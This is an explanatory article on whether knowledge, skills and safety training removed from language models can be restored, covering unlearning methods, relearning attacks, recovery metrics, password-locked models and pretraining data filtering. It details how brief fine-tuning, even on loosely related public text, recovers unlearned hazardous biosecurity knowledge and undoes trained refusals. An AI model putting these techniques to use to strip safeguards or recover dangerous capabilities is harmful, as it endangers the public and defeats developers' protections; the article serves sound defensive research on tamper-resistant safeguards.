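# Can capabilities and safeguards removed from AI systems be restored?

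## What does it mean to remove something from an AI system, and to restore it?

The developer of an AI system such as a chatbot can remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject, an unwanted skill, a filter on its answers, or the public's access to the whole system. Developers do this for safety, for legal reasons or to correct a mistake. Other people remove things too, most often the protections. A removal lasts only as long as restoring what was removed takes more effort or money than anyone who wants it back is able or willing to spend. How much it takes depends a good deal on where in the system the removed part was.

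### How a language model is made and deployed

A language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each of its simple processing units affects the next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make the next prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't teach it to behave in any particular way. Fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller dataset, then turns it into an assistant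 that answers questions and refuses some of them.

Because models are built this way, a developer cannot delete a capability (something a model can do or knows, whether or not it normally shows it) as one deletes a file. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, states that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Whatever a model can do with virology depends on numbers in its weights that also serve other subjects, so there is no separate virology entry to delete.

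A finished model is only one component of an AI system. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A deployed system usually has a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation. It also has rules about who may use it and how, and it may have filters that block harmful questions or answers. A safeguard is anything that someone has added to stop a system from using a capability harmfully, including filters, access rules and refusals trained into the model's weights.

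| Layer | What someone can remove there | What restoring it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Texts on a subject, before the model learns from them | Teaching the subject to the finished model |
| Weights | Knowledge, a skill or a trained refusal | Further training, or a saved copy of the earlier weights |
| System prompt | An instruction | Editing a few lines of text |
| Filters | A check on questions or answers | Switching the filter back on |
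| Access rules | Use of the model, for some people or for all | Reopening access, or finding a copy elsewhere |

Who can access these layers depends on how the developer releases the model. With closed weights, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and outsiders send in requests. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, run them on a private computer and change them. Some companies keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model through a programming interface, which changes its behaviour without giving them a copy. An open-weight release includes whatever the developer built into the weights, but not the filters and access rules on the developer's own servers. Whoever downloads the model decides whether to replace those.

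### Four different events under one word

People use "removal" to mean very different things. In the plainest case, a developer erases a capability. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved part of the network for biology. Articles that a classifier had confidently labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For articles confidently labelled as non-biology, the researchers switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights, which held most of the biology knowledge, to zero.

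*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact definition of removal. The definition applies to a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A procedure has fully removed the answer if, apart from chance variation, it would have left the same weights had the other year been correct. Formally, the mutual information I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) must equal zero, where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the removal procedure, so that examining the weights would reveal nothing about the year. Researchers cannot measure this quantity directly in a real model, so they estimate it by trying to recover the answer.

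A developer can also hide a capability while leaving it in the model's weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it does not. The researchers then tried to unlock the hidden skill by fine-tuning, as an auditor might who suspects that a model can do more than it appears to. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It is meant to erase what the model learned from that data, and much of the dispute about it concerns how often it only hides what was learned.

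Removing a safeguard is different, because the model already has the capability. Bengio and colleagues describe how users can fine-tune an open-weight model to undo the developer's safety training. The model then answers questions it used to refuse, without having learned anything new about the subject.

Finally, someone can withdraw access to a model without changing its weights. For example, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

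### Reversibility as a cost

Whether the model with the zeroed biology weights can be restored depends on who is trying to restore it. If its developer saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment) from just before the zeroing, they can restore the model by loading that file. An outsider who has downloaded only the zeroed version needs biology texts, computing time and some skill. An outsider who can only send questions to a hosted copy cannot make even a small repair to the weights.

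Formal definitions of reversibility also depend on the resources available for recovery. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) measure a model's performance before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, a brief round of fine-tuning meant to bring the removed knowledge back. They class the forgetting as reversible if performance on the removed material returns almost to its original level, and as irreversible if a large gap persists. The person relearning has no access to the original training corpus and may use only as much data as the forget set contains (the data whose influence the developer wants removed). Relearning worked fastest on the forget set itself and more slowly on unrelated text or the retain set (the data whose influence should stay). "Irreversible" in their sense therefore means not reversed within these limits. Someone with the original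 data and enough money could always train a new model from scratch, which puts an upper limit on the cost of recovering almost any capability.

How complete the restoration has to be also changes the price. The recovery fraction expresses completeness as the share of the lost performance that an attempt brings back:

recovery fraction = (score after restoration − score after removal) ÷ (original score − score after removal)

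Suppose a model scores 80 on a chemistry test, 30 after a removal and 70 after someone tries to restore the capability. The removal took away 50 points and the attempt returned 40 of them, so the recovery fraction is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The recovery cost is the data, computation, money, time and access the attempt required. Neither measure is much use without the other. If reaching 0.8 took an afternoon and reaching 1.0 would take a month, an attacker who can make do with 0.8 could undo the removal in an afternoon, but a hospital that needs the whole capability back would need a month.

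The same formula works for a safeguard if the score is, for example, the share of harmful requests a model refuses. It also works for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Lower loss is better, so both differences in the formula change sign and the fraction stays the same.

Some published figures resemble recovery fractions but are calculated differently. Deeb and Roger use a "recovery rate", which divides the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. They do not subtract the score the model still had after the removal. In the chemistry example, a restoration attempt that changed nothing would score about 0.38 (30 ÷ 80) on a plain ratio like this, but its recovery fraction would be zero. The difference is largest on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points.

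Subtraction can also make a weaker removal look more protective than it is. If a weaker removal leaves the chemistry score at 60 and an attacker again reaches 70, the recovery fraction is only 0.5, but the attacker still ends up with a model that scores the same. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) raises this problem for raw score gains, which are hard to interpret when models have different scores after unlearning. It therefore compares versions with nearly identical scores before the attack. Without such matching, studies should report the final score alongside the fraction.

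### The never-trained control

Even an accurate measure of how much fine-tuning restores a removed subject doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the weights. If a model regains the subject after a thousand steps, the fine-tuning may have made existing knowledge accessible again, or it may have taught the model the subject again. Deeb and Roger considered the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time.

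One way to get a baseline is to train a second model of the same design without the unwanted material, then fine-tune both models on that material in the same way. Researchers call the second model an oracle or a retain model, though "never-trained control" is plainer. A removal is deep if restoring the capability takes about as much training as teaching it to the control. If it takes much less, some of the capability survived. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) builds this comparison into its tests of unlearning metrics: under relearning, a model that passes as unlearned should behave like one that never saw the data. The paper uses a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors, so the control could not have learned those facts elsewhere. Many of the unlearned models reacquired the facts faster than the control learned them.

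*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides probably the clearest evidence that behaviour alone cannot show whether a capability has been removed. The researchers trained a model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. To a user, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the control learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only from the control's outputs, was about as slow as the control. The pattern was the same with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Since the bilingual model and the control had nearly the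 same outputs before fine-tuning, the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still held.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how deep each removal went. They counted how many tokens (word fragments) of biology text each model needed to predict biology as well as a model with nothing removed, which corresponds to a recovery fraction of 1. A model put through a standard unlearning method needed 13 million tokens. A control trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and a stricter control, also trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 92 million. The unlearned model therefore recovered with about a seventh of the text needed to learn the subject for the first time. The model with the zeroed weights needed 92 million, the same as the stricter control, so by this test its biology had been erased.

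Undoing a removal can even take more training than teaching the material to a model that was simply trained without it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left the most strongly medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also pushed the model towards worse predictions on some of those documents. At about one billion weights, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, roughly twenty times the 0.10 million needed by a control with the filtering alone. A model cannot have less than no knowledge in its weights, so the extra training has to reflect an added obstacle to learning. That obstacle counts towards tamper resistance, the amount of deliberate modification that a removal or safeguard survives.

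Token counts from these experiments are not directly comparable, because the subject, the training text and the score to be reached all differed. A filtered model of 254 million weights needed 85 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, while one of 224 million weights needed 0.12 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, about 700 times fewer. The ratio to the control is easier to compare across experiments, though it also varies with the material. *UNO* (2025) reports that, after brief relearning, every unlearned image generator trained on handwritten digits produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained control did, while every one trained on celebrity faces recovered more than the control.

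Using a never-trained model as the control has two practical weaknesses. First, filters miss some material, so the model has often seen a little of the subject. It then learns the subject faster than it otherwise would, which can make a removal look deeper than it is. Second, the control has to be trained from scratch. *UNO* left out its largest dataset for that reason, and the language models in the experiments with Korean, biology and medicine had between 100 million and about one billion weights, far fewer than leading systems have. If a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, its developer would have to pay much of that sum again to learn how deep a removal went.

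### Opposite wishes for capabilities and safeguards

People usually want a removed capability, such as dangerous knowledge, to be hard for outsiders to restore, and a removed safeguard, such as a trained refusal, to be easy for whoever is responsible for the system to restore. These are reasonable defaults, though there are exceptions, such as a researcher who has good use for the biology that a developer took out. The two goals conflict because knowledge and trained refusals sit in the same weights, and fine-tuning changes both. A method that made weights hard to modify in general would protect the removal of a capability, but it would also make safeguards harder to restore.

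Whether a restored safeguard reaches users also depends on who controls access to the model. The host of a closed model can restore a safeguard once, and every user gets the repaired version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version too, but cannot make anyone switch to it, so unrepaired copies may stay in use even when the repair is technically easy.

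## Does unlearning delete a capability or only hide it?

Shilov and colleagues could erase biology from a small model by zeroing a block of weights because they had reserved that block before training. Most models have no such block, so developers usually turn to unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, point out that the term originally meant making a model statistically close to one retrained without the data to be forgotten (the forget set), a strict definition tied to the right to be forgotten in European data protection law. Because retraining is so expensive, developers commonly use methods that aim only for poor performance on the forget set, which is easier to compute. Experiments since 2024 suggest that these methods hide much more than they delete.

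### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Ordinary training computes a loss of −log *p* for each word in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next word, and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Gradient ascent computes the same loss on the forget set and shifts the weights to raise it. Suppose a model completes "The World Health Organization was founded in" with "1948" at a probability of 0.9, a loss of about 0.1. After some steps of gradient ascent, the probability might be 0.01 and the loss 4.6, and after more steps, 0.0001 and 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point.

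It doesn't slow down either. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score behind the correct word is *p* − 1. Its size is 0.1 while the model still gives the answer a 90% chance, and 0.99 once that chance is down to 1%. The updates keep arriving at nearly full strength after the model has stopped giving the answer, and they can damage weights that other subjects need. To limit the damage, developers usually add a term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger use a version called gradient difference:

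L = −L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

Training lowers L by raising the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 to stop gradient ascent from running away. NPO compares the probability *p* that the current model gives a forget-set text with the probability *p*₀ that the original model gave it. The objective, averaged over the forget set, is

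L(NPO) = (2/β) · log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The ratio *p*/*p*₀ cannot fall below zero, so neither can the loss. Differentiating shows how the brake works: each update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = *p*/*p*₀. At the start *r* is 1 and so is the multiplier, which makes the first step of NPO identical to gradient ascent. With β = 1, the multiplier has shrunk to about 0.02 by the time the text is a hundredth as probable as it was.

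NPO's brake greatly reduced both damage and forgetting, compared with gradient ascent, when Xu and colleagues sent 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights. The model's accuracy was initially 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Gradient ascent lowered these scores to 9.1% and 6.2%, while NPO with the same step size lowered them to about 51% and 52%.

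Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024, works on activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The developer picks a layer and a fixed random direction *u*. Training then adjusts the weights of a few layers so that forget-set texts produce activations *h* close to a scaled copy of that random direction, while retain-set texts produce the same activations as in the original model:

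L(RMU) = ‖*h*(forget) − *c*·*u*‖² + α · ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *c* is the scale of the noise and *h*₀ is the original model's activation. When someone asks about a removed subject, the later layers receive something like noise and produce a useless answer. Most of the network's weights are unchanged.

None of these objectives measures what is left in the weights. A procedure can produce the same low probability or scrambled activation by destroying the knowledge or by only preventing the model from retrieving it when asked the question.

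### Recovery from the removed data and from other data

In the mildest of Xu and colleagues' runs, one round of gradient ascent on arXiv abstracts and GitHub code lowered Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4%. One pass of fine-tuning on the same material raised it to 76.6%, regaining 11.2 of the 13.5 points lost, a recovery fraction of about 0.83. The gradient ascent also lowered retain-set accuracy from 65.5% to 54.0%, nearly as large a drop, so even this mild unlearning was poorly targeted.

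The 0.83 may partly reflect relearning rather than hidden knowledge, because the model was fine-tuned on the forget set itself and the experiment had no control model that had never been trained on that material. Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule this out. They chose facts that would not help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and sorted them into five groups of 157 questions. They unlearned all five groups from Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. Any fact the model recovered from the fifth group must already have been in its weights.

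They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, setting each method's strength so that it lowered the model's retain-set accuracy by no more than 5%. The facts came from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Retraining for at most six passes over 628 questions brought every unlearned model back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This percentage is their recovery rate, which is higher than a recovery fraction. For example, if the original model scored 80% on a four-option test and the unlearned model had fallen to chance, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a recovery fraction of about 0.83. Even so, most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than deleted.

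The results differed for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented people, then applied unlearning methods to remove them. After RMU, retraining again brought most of the birth years back. After gradient difference or wrong-answer training, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. The retrained models must therefore have scored below 35%, since the original model cannot have scored above 100%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so two of the three methods came close to real deletion on this dataset. This is only one dataset, but it raises a doubt about benchmarks such as TOFU, a set of facts about fictitious authors that developers also teach by fine-tuning before unlearning. Success on such benchmarks may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining, which is where dangerous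 knowledge usually comes from.

An attacker may not have the removed facts to train on. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore tried relearning from publicly available material. They unlearned WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity texts from the open-weight model Zephyr-7b. They then found public articles related to 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that did not directly answer any test question. After brief fine-tuning on those paragraphs, the unlearned model answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the answer options, and a language model graded its answers from 1 to 10.

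The original model scored 5.92. In the runs that used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67 and relearning raised it to 5.2, a recovery fraction of 0.83. NPO lowered the score to 1 and relearning raised it to 5.08, also a recovery fraction of 0.83. For gradient difference, the scores were 1.09 and 5.2, a recovery fraction of 0.85. These grades are weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's accuracies. The unlearned model tended to produce garbled text, so part of the gain may come from restored fluency, and a grade from a language model doesn't establish that an answer would work in a laboratory.

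RMU resisted relearning somewhat better. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences about the removed material. Relearning also worked much better when they knew which layer the developer had scrambled. With gradient ascent on TOFU, relearning recovered a missing book title in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning.

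### Why loosely related data is enough

Hu and colleagues explain their result by proposing that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the associations between words in place, so restoring one word also restores the words associated with it. They fine-tuned a model on long lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared side by side, unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, although the retraining text never contained that name after "Anthony". When the pair appeared seven times per list, 17 steps of retraining brought it back in every test. The rate was 23% with three appearances and zero with one.

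In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute that recovery depends on how closely the training data matches the unlearned topic. An earlier benchmark had reported stronger recovery from data closer in topic, but its datasets differed in size, so models often trained for more steps on the more relevant data. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry Potter.

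Their own experiment on TOFU tested whether retraining on the same topic or on the same sentence form restores forgotten answers. The model had to forget the full names of ten authors. One retraining set asked other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. The other used the same wording as the forgotten questions but asked for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent to unlearn the names, retraining on the first set restored none of them, even though its answers contained the names. Retraining on the second set restored them within a few updates.

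Yoon and colleagues found the likely reason by splitting each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the loss on the stock phrasing rose faster than the loss on the name. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore of the stock phrasing, and any text with the same phrasing could repair it. One of Hu and colleagues' results fits this explanation. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9%, no better than gibberish. The two explanations can both be true, since a stock phrase and a name are also linked because they occurred together.

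All of these recoveries required changing the weights. Xu and colleagues used 100 rounds of gradient ascent to reduce Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to zero, then tried to recover it by rewording the questions, using a jailbreak prompt, supplying five examples from the forget set, and compressing the weights to lower precision. None of these methods brought accuracy above 0.03%, whereas relearning brought it to 78.2%. Unlearning this heavy may stop people who can only send prompts from recovering anything, but people who can fine-tune the model can recover almost all of the removed material. Lighter unlearning protects less well even against prompts. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions exposed removed material.

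### When forgetting became permanent

Xu and colleagues sort unlearning outcomes by whether relearning reverses the forgetting and by how much else the model loses. They call forgetting catastrophic if unlearning causes a large drop in performance on the retain set as well as the forget set, and non-catastrophic if the retain set is hardly affected. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible and non-catastrophic. The definitions have no numerical cut-offs, which Xu and colleagues say are hard to set because they depend on the method and the task.

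The table shows five of their runs on Yi-6B. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Unlearning run | Relearning data | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Recovery fraction | Retain set after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 1 request, small steps | Forget set | 65.4% | 76.6% | 0.83 | 54.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, medium steps | Forget set | 9.1% | 80.0% | 1.02 | 6.2% |
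| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, large steps | Forget set | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE, 50 requests | Part of the retain set | 37.8% | 46.9% | 0.22 | 55.9% |
| Gradient difference with WAGLE, 50 requests, larger steps | Unrelated text | 27.8% | 31.5% | 0.07 | 51.4% |

After unlearning, the two runs with 100 requests look much alike, with accuracy close to zero on both the forget set and the retain set. In the run with medium steps, relearning restored everything, including retain-set accuracy and the score on school mathematics, which rose from zero back to 39.9%. In the run with steps six times as large, relearning restored almost nothing, but the forget set was gone because unlearning had destroyed nearly everything the model could do. Its accuracy on common-sense questions with five options fell from 73.1% to 19.3%, about what guessing would give, and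 was still 19.7% after relearning. Its mathematics score stayed at zero, and no developer would release a model this damaged.

Repeated unlearning requests can have the same effect as large steps. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent with a fixed step size to unlearn mathematical reasoning from Qwen-2.5-7B, another open-weight model. After six requests, its score on school mathematics had fallen from 80.1% to zero, and relearning brought it back to 77.8%. After 100 requests, the score stayed at zero even after relearning. If a company processes deletion requests as they come in, damage that looks recoverable after the first few can therefore become permanent later.

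Heavy damage to a model also doesn't guarantee that the targeted knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until retain-set accuracy fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates the model was supposed to have forgotten.

The last two rows of the table come closest to permanent, targeted forgetting. WAGLE estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and changes only those. Combined with gradient difference, it left a gap in forget-set accuracy of 32 points after relearning on part of the retain set and 47 points after relearning on unrelated text. Xu and colleagues call the result "seemingly irreversible". They found similar results on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B after relearning on unrelated text, with recovery fractions of 0.16 and 0.21.

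The comparison with plain gradient ascent makes this result somewhat more convincing. In another of their runs, 100 requests of gradient ascent had reduced forget-set accuracy to zero, and training on the same kind of unrelated text restored 83% of the lost accuracy. Part of that difference may be because the earlier model had collapsed completely, so training on any text helped it. A more serious limitation is that the WAGLE runs did not include relearning on the forget set. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore most of the lost performance. Performance on the retain set also fell by 10 to 14 points, which is a lot for unlearning that is meant to be targeted.

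When RMU was run harshly, with repeated unlearning requests and large steps, accuracy fell to 2.3% on the forget set and 5.1% on the retain set. Relearning raised accuracy to 56.8% on the retain set but only 45.5% on the forget set. A larger share of the lasting loss was on the forget set than with gradient ascent, but much of the accuracy on that set still came back.

### Three explanations for cheap recovery

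Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argued that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing capabilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes when they appear. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so a little more fine-tuning should be able to remove the wrapper. The account also explains Deeb and Roger's odd result with the birthdays. If fine-tuning adds only a wrapper, facts taught by fine-tuning are in the wrapper too, and unlearning can remove them. Deeb and Roger suspect this explanation themselves.

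They also built a wrapper deliberately. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the frozen weights. Accuracy on the removed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%, a recovery fraction of 0.76. This known wrapper therefore behaved much like ordinary unlearning of pretrained facts. That makes the wrapper account of ordinary unlearning plausible but doesn't prove it, and two results fit it poorly. RMU hid the fine-tuned birthdays without removing them, and relearning never undid the damage from the harshest runs of gradient ascent.

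Xu and colleagues look for the explanation in the model's internal representations, the patterns of activation that each layer produces for a given text. After a single round of unlearning, these patterns had barely changed, even where accuracy had dropped. To measure larger changes, they find the two main directions in which each layer's activations vary, and average how far the activations have moved along them. In Yi-6B, the average distance after 100 requests with medium steps was 11.5, and relearning reduced it to 1.4. With large steps, the distance was 133, and relearning reduced it only to 105. The distance could therefore be used to predict, before any relearning, which of two equally useless models would recover.

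This measure is less useful for comparing different models. Qwen3-14B had drifted by 40, yet its forget-set accuracy recovered from 48.4% to 77.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had drifted by only 34, and its accuracy stayed close to zero. A developer would have to calibrate the measure for each model by running the relearning test it is supposed to replace. Recovery is also possible after RMU, which is designed to scramble representations. At a medium step size, forget-set accuracy rose from 22.1% to 78.5%, and the representations returned almost to where they had been. Intact representations are therefore associated with easy recovery but aren't required for it, apparently because the remaining weights can rebuild them.

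A third explanation concerns the shape of the loss. For a small change δ in the weights θ,

log *p*(answer; θ + δ) ≈ log *p*(answer; θ) + ∇log *p*(answer; θ) · δ

If the gradient ∇log *p* is large, the loss surface is steep, and a tiny weight change δ can make a correct answer improbable without disturbing much else. An equally tiny step back would restore it. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy can collapse while the deeper layers hardly change. Yoon and colleagues found that text with the same sentence form as the forgotten text pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as the forgotten text itself, while text about the same authors pushed them in a much less similar direction. This helps explain why the step back doesn't need the original data.

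Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that a sharper loss surface makes a removed capability easier to recover, but they don't establish whether a flat surface would make recovery harder in a model that still works. The researchers estimated how sensitive the loss was to each weight. In runs that relearning could reverse, the sensitivities returned to their original pattern, while in irreversible runs the loss surface stayed flatter. But the models with flat surfaces were already producing nonsense, so small changes to their weights made little difference.

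### Methods designed to survive relearning

Sharpness-aware unlearning takes the last explanation as a design rule. At each step it looks for the small change to the weights that would best undo the forgetting, and trains the model so that the forgetting holds even then:

minimise over θ the maximum, for ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, of L(θ + δ)

Here L is any unlearning objective, and ρ is the largest weight change that the developer wants the unlearning to withstand. The method should slow down brief relearning, which moves the weights only a little, but it is not designed to protect against an attacker who trains longer and moves them further than ρ. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the 2026 work that matched its models' scores before attacking them, instead targets minor components of the representations, which are directions in which activations vary relatively little.

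Yoon and colleagues' remedy, based on their finding about sentence form, was to have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning so that no single wording dominated. Gradient ascent then raised the loss on the names about as much as on the phrasing around them. After 50 unlearning steps, relearning on name questions about other authors brought back none of the names, whereas without the paraphrases it had brought them back quickly. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score on the retain set of 0.31, against 0.16 without the paraphrases.

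This is the most encouraging result among these methods, and it comes from the method's own designers. The retraining data in that test had the fixed question format that the paraphrases were meant to counter, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who has varied questions or part of the forget set. The facts also came from TOFU, which means they were fine-tuned into the model, and Deeb and Roger found fine-tuned facts easier to delete.

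Protections of this sort have done worse when outsiders tested them. RepNoise, a method from 2024, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore them. Deeb and Roger obtained a protected model from its designers and tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. At some settings, the protected model did as well on the removed facts as the original model did after the same retraining. Another method, Tampering Attack Resistance, was vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights, according to its own designers. WAGLE did better when tested by Xu and colleagues, who had not designed it, but their test used relearning without the forget set.

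Recovering a capability includes searching for settings that work, and a defence can look strong simply because its testers tried too few. An attacker who has the weights can repeat the attempt as often as their computing resources allow, and each attempt is short for models of seven or eight billion weights. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights did, even though LoRA needs far fewer resources. Removing the material from the training data avoids much of this problem, but developers must decide to do so before they train the model.

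A company that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning has more options. It can reapply the unlearning update after a customer's training or inspect the customer's data beforehand. Inspecting by topic would catch uploaded virology papers but miss harmless-looking questions that have the same form as the forgotten ones. Yoon and colleagues note that refusing data because of its sentence structure would turn away ordinary customers.

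## Can a capability be kept out so that it stays out?

Relearning easily undoes most unlearning because much of the removed knowledge is still in the weights. The alternative is to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge during pretraining. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls the filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Experiments support this when the filtered knowledge covers a whole subject. They also suggest that the computing needed to undo these pretraining methods costs little, so much depends on whether an attacker can get suitable texts.

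### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove biology that could help someone build a biological weapon. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion tokens of more selective material. As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous biology, they used the biosecurity questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Deeb and Roger also used.

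They had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter dropped all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the total in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A list of words can't distinguish a paper on making viruses more infectious from an ordinary biology lesson, so the filter also dropped a lot of harmless text. A gentler version used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to drop, and removed 4.96% of all documents in the second phase. Running the word list and the classifier over both phases took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

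The researchers tested the models in two ways. On 868 multiple-choice questions, chosen so that other models could not guess the answers from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. On 1,076 questions where the models rated each answer separately and could not compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that models gain some points on multiple-choice tests by exploiting the format. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark.

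The filter lowered the average score on general tests only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%. A model whose second-phase training data went through the gentler filter scored 57.9%.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, one of the strongest defences that a developer can add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small sets of added weights so that harmless texts produce the same activations as before. For texts on the unwanted subject, it pushes the new activation *h* towards a right angle with the original activation *h*₀ (*h* · *h*₀ = 0), so that later layers can't use the old pattern. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations in the way that best brings back the unwanted answers, and trains the model to withstand the disturbance.

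Before any attack, the two kinds of defence worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the others.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP collection of biosecurity papers for up to about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This material was nearly ideal for an attacker because it includes papers that the benchmark's designers used to write the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering resisted the attack more than ten times as long as the defences added after training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the most any such defence has withstood in outside testing is several hundred steps.

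The two defences also responded differently to harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so a defence that fails this test may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

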